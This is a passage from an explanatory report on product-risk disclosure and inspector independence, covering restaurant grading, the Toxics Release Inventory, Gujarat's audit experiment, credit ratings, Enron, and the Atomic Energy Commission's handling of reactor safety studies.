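The example above shows why. Suppose disclosure is voluntary and buyers think half of all firms have tested. A firm that does not test sells its product for 0.41. A firm that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so it gets 0.59 on average. Now suppose the law requires firms to publish all test results. Buyers know that a silent firm has not tested, so they pay 0.5 for its product. A firm that tests also gets 0.5 on average, because bad results lower its price as much as good ones raise it. It therefore loses whatever it spends on the test, and a firm that suspects its product is worse than average will be especially reluctant to test.

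*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) extended this argument to products that can injure people. In its model, a firm can change its price and sales after learning the risk, so testing has some value to the firm even if it must publish the result. That value is generally less than the value to society, and is exactly half of it if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If firms can keep bad results secret, more of them test, and some find good news that reaches consumers. Polinsky and Shavell show that this benefit can outweigh the harm from hidden bad news, but they could not find a simple rule for when it does.

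Their result gives weak support for letting companies keep dangerous findings secret. The extra information that reaches the public under voluntary disclosure is all good news, but the findings about lead and asbestos that could have saved lives were bad news. However, a firm in their model chooses its safety measures before it learns the risk, so the model leaves out one benefit of testing, which is that a real company may correct a fault it finds in private.

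Liability for injuries changes the result only under some rules. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product does, whether or not it was careless. Consumers can then expect full compensation, so in the model they don't need to know the risk, and the firm adds the expected damages to its price. Under negligence, a firm that takes the required care pays nothing, so the problem of hidden results returns. Strict liability works this way only if the company can pay and victims can prove their case, which was hard for people harmed by asbestos or cigarettes.

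A duty to test removes the perverse effect, because a firm can no longer profit from not knowing. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure. They doubt that it can, and cite two American rules that require only limited testing. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is poisonous.

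### Silence in the laboratory

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling under conditions close to those Grossman and Milgrom assumed. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. Both knew that the sender had seen the number, so the receiver had no reason to think a silent sender didn't know it.

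If receivers had reasoned like Grossman's buyers, they would have guessed 1 whenever a sender hid the number, and senders would have shown every number above 1. Instead, senders showed the high numbers and hid the low ones, because many receivers guessed too high when they saw nothing. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, and those who expected higher guesses hid more.

In a laboratory game, receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A diner who falls ill the next day gets such feedback, but someone who breathes lead or asbestos dust may get none for decades. Buyers are therefore least likely to learn to distrust silence when the harm is slow. A professional buyer or a regulator might do better than the volunteers in the game, who had only small sums at stake.

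### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grade cards, marked A, B or C, to display in their windows. County inspectors had already been scoring kitchens, but few customers saw the scores, and only about a quarter of restaurants would have earned an A. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that after the cards appeared, inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by an estimated 20 per cent compared with the rest of California.

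Some cities in Los Angeles County required restaurants to display their hygiene grade cards and others let them choose, but Jin and Leslie found little difference in the results. Unravelling could explain this, because inspectors had visited every restaurant and customers could guess that one without a card had a poor grade. Owners may also have displayed their cards because they expected their city to make it compulsory.

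The effect on illness is much less certain than it first appeared. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck southern California in the years before grading began. When the outbreak ended, illness fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their grading. When they applied the original method to those counties, they found the same apparent benefit. They also showed that the 20 per cent figure depended on leaving out the most common foodborne infection after salmonella.

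In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) still found a clear fall in hospital admissions in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but no significant fall relative to the rest of southern California. That could be because the cards also improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, for example in restaurant chains. But the neighbouring counties are the better comparison, because the outbreak struck them as well, so the 20 per cent figure is not reliable evidence that grading prevented illness. The data don't rule out an effect either. A few outbreaks accounted for most of the admissions, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that sounder methods could miss even a large effect in so few years of data.

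Higher scores do not prove that kitchens got cleaner, either. *Fudging the Nudge*, an article on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious weaknesses in how officials designed and applied grading. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure laws, reports grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Inspectors have a reason to be generous when they know that a point or two will drive customers away.

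Evidence that customers respond is stronger. In San Francisco, researchers worked with Yelp, a review website, to put the city's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that purchase intentions fell by 12 per cent for low-scoring restaurants, relative to higher-scoring ones. When Yelp added an alert to the pages of the worst restaurants, intentions fell by a further 9 per cent, and a restaurant with an alert was less likely to get a second one. The city had published the same scores before, but customers had to look for them.

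### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required US factories to report their annual releases of several hundred toxic chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency published the first figures, for 1987, in June 1989 as the Toxics Release Inventory. The law set no limit on the releases and relied on neighbours, journalists and investors to put pressure on the polluters.

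The economist James Hamilton studied 436 listed companies that appeared in the first release and found that they lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day it came out. That is a small loss for a large manufacturer, but it shows that the figures were new even to people who followed these companies for a living.

Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by about 46 per cent. How much of the fall was real is in dispute, because Congress required factories to disclose their releases but not to measure them. A factory without monitoring data could report a reasonable estimate, so it could cut its reported pollution by changing how it made the estimate. In 1990 the National Wildlife Federation, a conservation group, examined the factories with the largest early reductions and attributed much of the change to new estimation methods,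 reporting rules and lower production.

Hamilton and the political scientist Scott de Marchi later compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors. When factories reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show a similar drop. They also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many collections of real measurements, about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9. The monitor readings fitted this pattern, but the factories' figures for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that some of those figures were guessed or made up.

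The law also exempted factories that handled less than a set amount of a chemical. A factory that went slightly below the threshold could stop reporting, and its releases would disappear from the total as if they had fallen to zero. The economist Lori Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

Some of the national decline was probably real, since the comparison with air monitors found mismatches for only some chemicals. It is harder to say how much of the decline disclosure caused. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and from 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked large polluters to make voluntary cuts. Nobody collected national figures before 1987, so, unlike with steamboat explosions, there is no earlier trend to compare with.

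### What a disclosure law needs

The duty to test matters most, because without it a company can avoid bad results by not testing, or by estimating instead of measuring, as American factories did. The law has to name the test, or the company can pick an easy one. It also has to require the company to report every result, or the company can run ten tests and report only the best three. A fixed test will miss some dangers, as the bicycle rule misses heavy riders, so someone has to keep it up to date.

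The results must also be comparable. Restaurant grades let a customer compare two kitchens at a glance, provided that inspectors score them the same way. The Toxics Release Inventory was less useful for comparison because it counted pounds, and a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. Leslie, quoted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), warned that one grade would not suit health insurers, because some customers want the cheapest care and others the best. He also expected insurers to change their behaviour to get good grades, even if the criteria were poor.

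Disclosure helps only if someone can respond to it. A diner can choose another restaurant, but a family next to a chemical plant cannot easily move, and a worker may need the job. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) shows that a monopolist is less likely to disclose a possible harm when more of its customers are unaware of it. The most useful audience for disclosures about unfamiliar dangers may therefore be a regulator, insurer or large buyer who knows what to ask and can refuse the product.

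Finally, companies must expect to lose more by lying than by telling the truth. The unravelling argument assumes that companies cannot lie, and the rules of the laboratory game prevented lying. A government has to use penalties and inspections instead. Under the law that created the Toxics Release Inventory, a factory could be fined up to $25,000 a day, but a fine deters few false reports if officials rarely compare the reports with measurements. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can find out what a company knows because it can demand documents and question people under oath. Private auditors lack those powers, and their findings also depend on who chooses and pays them.

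## Who should choose and pay the inspector?

A company that needs an outside audit of its accounts or emissions usually picks the auditor, pays the bill and decides whether to hire the same firm next year, even though investors, regulators and neighbours also rely on the report. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the pollution regulator changed this arrangement for about half the factories, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Nobody has run such an experiment on credit ratings or company accounts, but both markets have the same conflict of interest and far more money at stake.

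### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. 3ie, which helped pay for the experiment, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the High Court responded by ordering highly polluting plants to have yearly audits by outside firms. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

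The court had considered conflicts of interest. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could take away a dishonest auditor's certificate. But the plant still chose and paid the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Plants paid 24,000 on average. Auditors could charge so little only by leaving out some measurements. Owners, auditors and the Board all told the economists that the reports were unreliable.

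### What the experiment changed

The study covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire a private auditor. The economists put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The economists assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
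2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the cost of doing the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within two weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

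The economists scored each reading as follows, then averaged the scores across pollutants:

error = (auditor's reading − engineers' reading) ÷ standard deviation of the engineers' readings

A negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings again at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For fine particles in chimney gas, the auditors had reported that 7 per cent of readings were above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where a made-up number would show compliance without attracting attention.

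| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |

The first two percentages are gaps between the share of readings that auditors reported as compliant and the share that engineers did. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants the economists assigned them, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

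Plants under the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, reports a 28 per cent fall for air and water pollutants combined, without showing this difference between them. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

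The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, probably because of how the Board punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity and water in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit. Once the Board could learn the truth, the dirtiest plants therefore had good reason to clean up, but plants slightly over the limit had little reason to do so.

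### Which part of the reform mattered?

The experiment can't resolve this, because every plant under the reformed system got all four parts of the reform. No group had random assignment without repeat readings, or a central fund without random assignment. Testing every combination of the four parts would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few in each to give clear results.

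The parts probably also depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a bribe on top of the fixed fee. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, even with some checks. And an auditor assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees still couldn't afford to take all the samples.

There is some weaker evidence on the separate parts of the reform. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy in 2010, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend at the plants under the reformed system but not at the others, though something else could have changed at the same time. The higher fee probably did little by itself. The economists estimated that doing the work properly added 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the reform added only 21,000 to the average payment, so an auditor who expected no checks would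 have made more money by taking the fee and not doing the work properly.

A reform in Italy comes closer to testing selection alone. Until 2011, mayors chose the auditors who oversaw their towns' budgets. The national government replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that had switched with towns still waiting. Debt repayments rose by 9 per cent and budget surpluses by 8 per cent, mainly because towns collected more property tax. Before the reform, 31 per cent of auditors lived in the town they audited and 57 per cent won a second term, and both figures fell to about 1 per cent. The test is imperfect because the draw also brought in thousands of new auditors. Healthier budgets also don't prove that the reports became more truthful, since Italian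 auditors advise towns as well as checking them.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in early 2015, after waiting three years for the High Court's approval. Software now assigns the auditors. But 3ie reports that in 2019 nobody was repeating the auditors' readings at the plants, and suggests that the cost or the influence of existing auditors might explain this. The state had therefore adopted a version that the economists had not tested, with no repeat readings to show whether auditors were still inventing figures. India's central government included random assignment in national rules that took effect in August 2025, but four months later the environment ministry was still choosing an agency to run the scheme.

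### Shopping for a credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscription, but in the early 1970s the large American agencies began to charge the issuer (the company or bank that sells the debt). By the 2000s, a bank packaging mortgages into bonds could show its plans to several agencies, get their preliminary ratings, and pay in full only for the ratings it chose to publish.

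Letting issuers choose which ratings to publish can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bond deserves a score of 50, and each agency's estimate is equally likely to be 40, 50 or 60. A single agency's estimate will average 50. If the issuer publishes only the higher of two estimates, the published score will average 54.4, and with the highest of three it will average 56.7. More competition therefore increases the inflation, unless investors know how many agencies the issuer asked and allow for it. Agencies can also relax their standards to win business, which economists call catering.

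The clearest evidence that who pays affects ratings is from the 1970s. The economists John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that when Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Moody's gave the same corporate bonds higher ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's began to charge issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Günther Strobl and Han Xia compared more recent ratings from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business to lose.

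John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied how one agency rated collateralized debt obligations, which are bonds backed by pools of other debts. The staff who monitored existing bonds made more accurate judgements than the staff who handled new business, and the difference between the two groups' judgements predicted later downgrades. In another study, Griffin, Tang and Jordan Nickerson found that top-rated collateralized debt obligations defaulted more often if both big agencies had rated them than if only one had. A bond that satisfied two honest agencies should be safer, so shopping alone would not produce that pattern. It fits better with agencies relaxing their standards to match each other.

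The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Issuers' payments to the rating agencies explain only part of this, since the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Charging investors instead also creates problems, because subscribers can share ratings with others, and a fund that already owns a bond may not want its rating lowered.

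In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to agree to charge in advance, so that an issuer had to pay even for a rating it disliked. The issuer could still choose a different agency the next time. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to new bonds of this type, much as the economists assigned auditors in Gujarat. Congress replaced the plan with a requirement to study it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, never put the plan into effect.

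### Enron and the audit regulator

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. When Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, they knew its accounting was aggressive, but they expected that the fees it paid could reach $100 million a year. One of Andersen's accounting experts had objected to some of Enron's methods. In March 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen removed the expert from any role in the audit.

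Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and required the partner in charge to change every five years. It moved the job of hiring and paying the auditor from the client's managers to a committee of its independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can fine them. Listed companies and brokers fund the Board through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm cannot reduce its inspector's income.

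The company still pays its auditor, however, and can replace one it finds too strict. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not. Gujarat's experience suggests that regular changes would not have been enough, since auditors there reported falsely even with a three-year limit.

Several studies suggest that inspections improved audits. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements once the new oversight began, presumably because they trusted the figures more. Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, including auditors in countries that did not let American inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses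 in its financial controls. These measures are indirect because nobody can take a second, independent reading of a company's true profit, as the engineers in Gujarat could with a chimney's emissions.

The inspectors still find many faults. In 2023, the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion in 46 per cent of the audits they examined. That figure doesn't represent all audits, because inspectors often pick risky ones. Auditors have also tried to cheat the inspections. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the Board planned to examine and revised the files beforehand. The firm agreed in 2019 to pay a $50 million penalty.

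### When reputation is enough

Defenders of client payment argue that a dishonest auditor risks losing the reputation that makes its approval worth buying. Let F be the profit from keeping a client happy with a false report, q the chance that someone exposes it, and L the future profit the auditor would then lose. Honesty pays if:

q × L > F

Suppose an inspector would lose a client worth 10 by reporting honestly, and would lose the rest of its business, worth 100, if it were caught lying. The inspector should then expect to lose money by lying only if the chance of exposure is over 10 per cent. A large firm with many clients has more to lose, so it should be harder to corrupt.

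By this reasoning, Andersen should have been very hard to corrupt. Enron's fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, and the scandal destroyed the firm within a year. But the partners who ran the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues add that even a well-meaning auditor cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests, and someone who doesn't notice his own bias will not weigh the risk of exposure. The Gujarat results suggest that incentives can still reduce such bias, since the same firms reported differently under the two systems.

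Reputation had some effect in Gujarat under the old system. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 auditors whom plants had chosen. Fifteen underreported pollution on average, but a few were accurate and stayed in business. More accurate auditors seemed to earn more, by about 12 per cent between the bottom quarter of the ranking and the top quarter, though with so few auditors this could be chance. Plants with accurate auditors also suffered fewer costly penalties. The likely explanation is that cleaner plants hired strict auditors to show the Board that they had nothing to hide. By Grossman's argument about silent sellers, dirtier plants should then have had to hire strict auditors too, but the Board did not treat a lenient auditor's report as an admission of guilt.

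Competition among inspectors does not solve the problem if clients are looking for leniency. In Gujarat, it drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that when a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default.

Expertise is a better reason to give the client some choice. A company knows which specialists understand its business, and a financial auditor needs time to learn a large client's books. In a later version of her study, Vannutelli found that the gains from random assignment were larger where the auditor had more expertise. A regulator can keep most of the benefit of expertise by drawing only from qualified auditors and assigning each one for several years at a time.

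Reputation can be enough to keep auditors honest when people who rely on a report soon find out whether it was true, can tell strict auditors from lenient ones, and act on the difference. The individuals who sign the report must also have more to lose than the client can offer them. Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds come fairly close to meeting these conditions, because investors can compare them with decades of defaults. Ratings of mortgage bonds in 2006 did not, because many of the bonds were new designs that had never been through a fall in house prices. Reports on a hazard that takes 40 years to kill do not meet the first condition at all.

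### Four choices that can be made separately

Lawmakers often treat independence as a single quality that an auditor has or lacks, but it depends on at least four decisions:

1. **Who selects the auditor?** It can be the client's managers, its independent directors, a regulator or a lottery. A lottery leaves the least room for favours, but only if everyone in the pool is competent.
2. **Who pays?** A client can pay without gaining much influence if someone else selects the auditor and sets the fee, as in Gujarat since 2015. Congress separated the two differently for steamboats in 1838, when judges appointed the inspectors and owners paid them.
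3. **Who checks the checker?** The most useful check is a repeat measurement that the auditor can't predict, by someone who doesn't compete for the same clients. Where nobody can repeat the measurement, as with company profits, inspectors have to examine how the auditor reached the opinion.
4. **Who may publish?** In Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment complains that the public rarely sees India's environmental audits. The American audit regulator publishes its inspection reports but leaves out the clients' names, and it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm corrects them within a year. An issuer shopping for a credit rating could simply leave the worse ones unpublished.

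## What happens when a regulator depends on the industry it regulates?

A regulator can depend on an industry because lawmakers have told it to help the industry grow, or because it needs the companies' engineers to tell it whether a product is safe. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a duty to promote nuclear power and repeatedly withheld its own safety experts' findings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX, and many FAA engineers did not understand a critical piece of software until after the first of two crashes. Congress ended the AEC's conflict of duties by splitting the agency in two, but it has found no equally simple way to end the FAA's reliance on Boeing's knowledge.

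### The Atomic Energy Commission's double task

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for making nuclear weapons, encouraging companies to build reactors and protecting the public from those reactors. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these jobs were incompatible within one agency. Both wrote as historians for the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so they had some reason to favour the split that created it. But the AEC's leaders were open about their priorities. Willard Libby, one of the five commissioners, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

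In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) advisory panel of outside experts reported that there was too little information to say the reactor would be safe there. The AEC's chairman then let slip to Congress that he was already planning to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one and refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan.

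Congress responded by making the panel's reports on licences public and requiring a hearing for every reactor. Its staff also considered splitting the AEC, but advised against it because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. The Detroit reactor partly melted in 1966, without harming anyone.

### The accident study that the AEC did not publish

Utilities would not run reactors without insurance, and private insurers offered at most $60 million for each one. Before Congress agreed to cover a further $500 million, it asked the AEC how bad an accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in March 1957 with a report known as WASH-740, which estimated that the worst accident they considered would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of damage. They had little basis for estimating the yearly chance of a major accident at any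 one reactor, and guessed that it was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

In 1964 a congressman asked for an update, because the insurance law would soon expire. Companies were by then ordering much larger reactors, which would hold more radioactive material. *Containing the Atom* (1992), by NRC historian J. Samuel Walker, reports that Brookhaven scientists estimated early on that an accident could kill 45,000 people. They later calculated that one could do $17 billion of damage and contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania.

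AEC officials hoped that a low probability would make these figures less alarming. They hired a consulting firm, which had records of only 1,500 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). The firm could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than one in 500 per reactor-year. A standard calculation gives the same answer. If the chance is p, the probability of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe is:

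(1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰

If p is the chance of a catastrophe per reactor-year, the probability of seeing none in 1,500 reactor-years falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 ÷ 1,500, or one in 500. By the same method, supporting a claim of one in a million would require three million reactor-years without a catastrophe. The firm's experts judged the real chance to be much lower, but they had not measured it.

The AEC needed alarming figures to justify the insurance and reassuring ones to license reactors near cities. Commissioner John Palfrey told his colleagues that they were treating the risk as small enough for large populations but too large for the manufacturers to bear. He wanted to publish the study. AEC staff had already shown drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, and the committee wanted a brief statement instead. In June 1965 the AEC sent Congress a two-page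 letter that gave no figures but said the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 report. When an opponent of nuclear power asked for the study, Palfrey replied that no new report existed or was planned. The AEC released the papers in 1973, after a Freedom of Information Act request.

Walker calls the suppression ill-advised but argues that engineers lost little by it, because the drafts contained no important new method. That may be true, but people who lived near proposed reactors had to decide whether to object, and the AEC withheld from them an account it had given to the industry.

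### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor core stays hot after it shuts down because its radioactive material keeps decaying. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. By 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) knew that the concrete building around a large reactor might not contain a melted core, so public safety depended on emergency cooling systems that hardly anyone had tested.

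In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model with a core nine inches long, compared with 12 feet in a real reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in too many ways to prove that the real systems would fail, but the computer programs that manufacturers and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) relied on had not predicted this result. The AEC withheld the results from the congressional committee that oversaw it, and in June 1971 it issued interim rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

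Critics forced the AEC to hold public hearings, which opened in January 1972. Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties, questioned witnesses for a coalition of environmental groups, with help from physicists at the Union of Concerned Scientists. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* sides with Ford, but most of its evidence comes from the AEC staff's own testimony and memos. Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that assessed reactor systems, had advised against the interim rules weeks before the AEC adopted them. A metallurgist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory named 28 colleagues who shared his doubts. The AEC had stopped funding his experiments after fuel rods swelled and burst at temperatures that the rules allowed. The manager of nuclear safety research in Idaho testified that AEC headquarters edited his laboratory's reports to avoid questions from the public.

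The AEC had moved Rosen to an advisory job as the hearings began, and the Idaho manager lost his post after testifying. The AEC denied that this was a reprisal. Its lawyers accidentally gave Ford a list of hints for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy."

The hearings lasted 135 days and led to somewhat stricter rules, which lowered the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. In larger tests from 1978, emergency cooling worked better than the licensing calculations had assumed, so the AEC may have been right about the equipment. But its managers could not have known this in 1971. Between 1965 and 1968 they had diverted or left unspent about $12 million meant for reactor safety research.

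The AEC's regulators were also overworked. Between 1965 and 1970 their number grew by about 50 per cent and their caseload by about 600 per cent, so each had nearly five times as many cases to handle.

### The split and the Rasmussen study

On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC. Two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and promotion. Critics had long wanted a separate regulator, but President Nixon had proposed the change mainly to get reactors licensed faster after the Arab oil embargo.

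The NRC inherited a study of accident risks that the AEC had commissioned in 1972 from Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rasmussen's team could not count meltdowns, because no commercial reactor had had one of the kind they were studying. They instead traced the sequences of failures that could lead to one, estimated the chance of each failure and multiplied. Suppose, for example, that an important pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and each of two emergency pumps fails one time in 100. The chance of losing the pipe and both pumps is then:

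1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

Multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent. If both pumps use the same cable and a fault in the cable stops both one time in 100, the chance is at least one in 100,000. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks when he set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire burned for seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

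Rasmussen's final report, published in October 1975, estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. Its executive summary compared nuclear power favourably with fires, dam failures and air crashes. In 1977 the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the report. The group concluded in September 1978 that the method was valuable but that Rasmussen had greatly understated the uncertainty. They could not tell whether his estimates were too high or too low, and thought the summary described the study poorly.

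On 18 January 1979, the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Chilk, 1979) told staff to send out the study only with the Lewis review and the NRC's statement attached. But the NRC told a correspondent that it had not withdrawn support for the study itself. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors* pointed out that the retraction came while the Carter administration was trying to promote nuclear power and speed up approvals.

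Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency system started correctly, but the operators misread their instruments and reduced its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted, though very little radioactivity escaped. Regulators had concentrated on sudden breaks in large pipes, although Rasmussen's main report had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed them on.

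### What the split changed

In 1965 the AEC concealed a study that would have embarrassed the nuclear industry. In 1979 the NRC publicised criticism of a study that had reassured people. One would expect this difference after Congress removed the regulator's duty to promote nuclear power, but the comparison rests on two episodes, and other things had changed too. By 1979 critics could use the Freedom of Information Act, reporters followed reactor safety closely, and a sceptical congressman had pressed for a review of the reassuring study.

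The NRC also kept most of the AEC's regulatory staff and procedures. A presidential commission on Three Mile Island found in 1979 that the AEC's old attitude of promoting nuclear power still influenced the agency. The accident, rather than the split, led the NRC to put at least two inspectors at every plant site, set stricter rules for training operators and open an office to study malfunctions. The companies that ran the plants set up their own peer review body.

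Lawmakers can also restore some of the old pressure without merging the agencies again. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In 2025 the president ordered it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. Both measures give the NRC's staff more reason to avoid delay without making the agency responsible for building reactors.

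### How Boeing approved its own aircraft

Like the AEC, the FAA once had to both promote and regulate its industry. Congress removed its duty to promote aviation in 1996, but the FAA continued to rely on manufacturers to help certify their own aircraft, an arrangement known as delegated certification. A company's engineers check parts of a design against the FAA's rules and sign approvals on the agency's behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, but under a system it introduced in 2005, a large manufacturer selects and manages them. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them.

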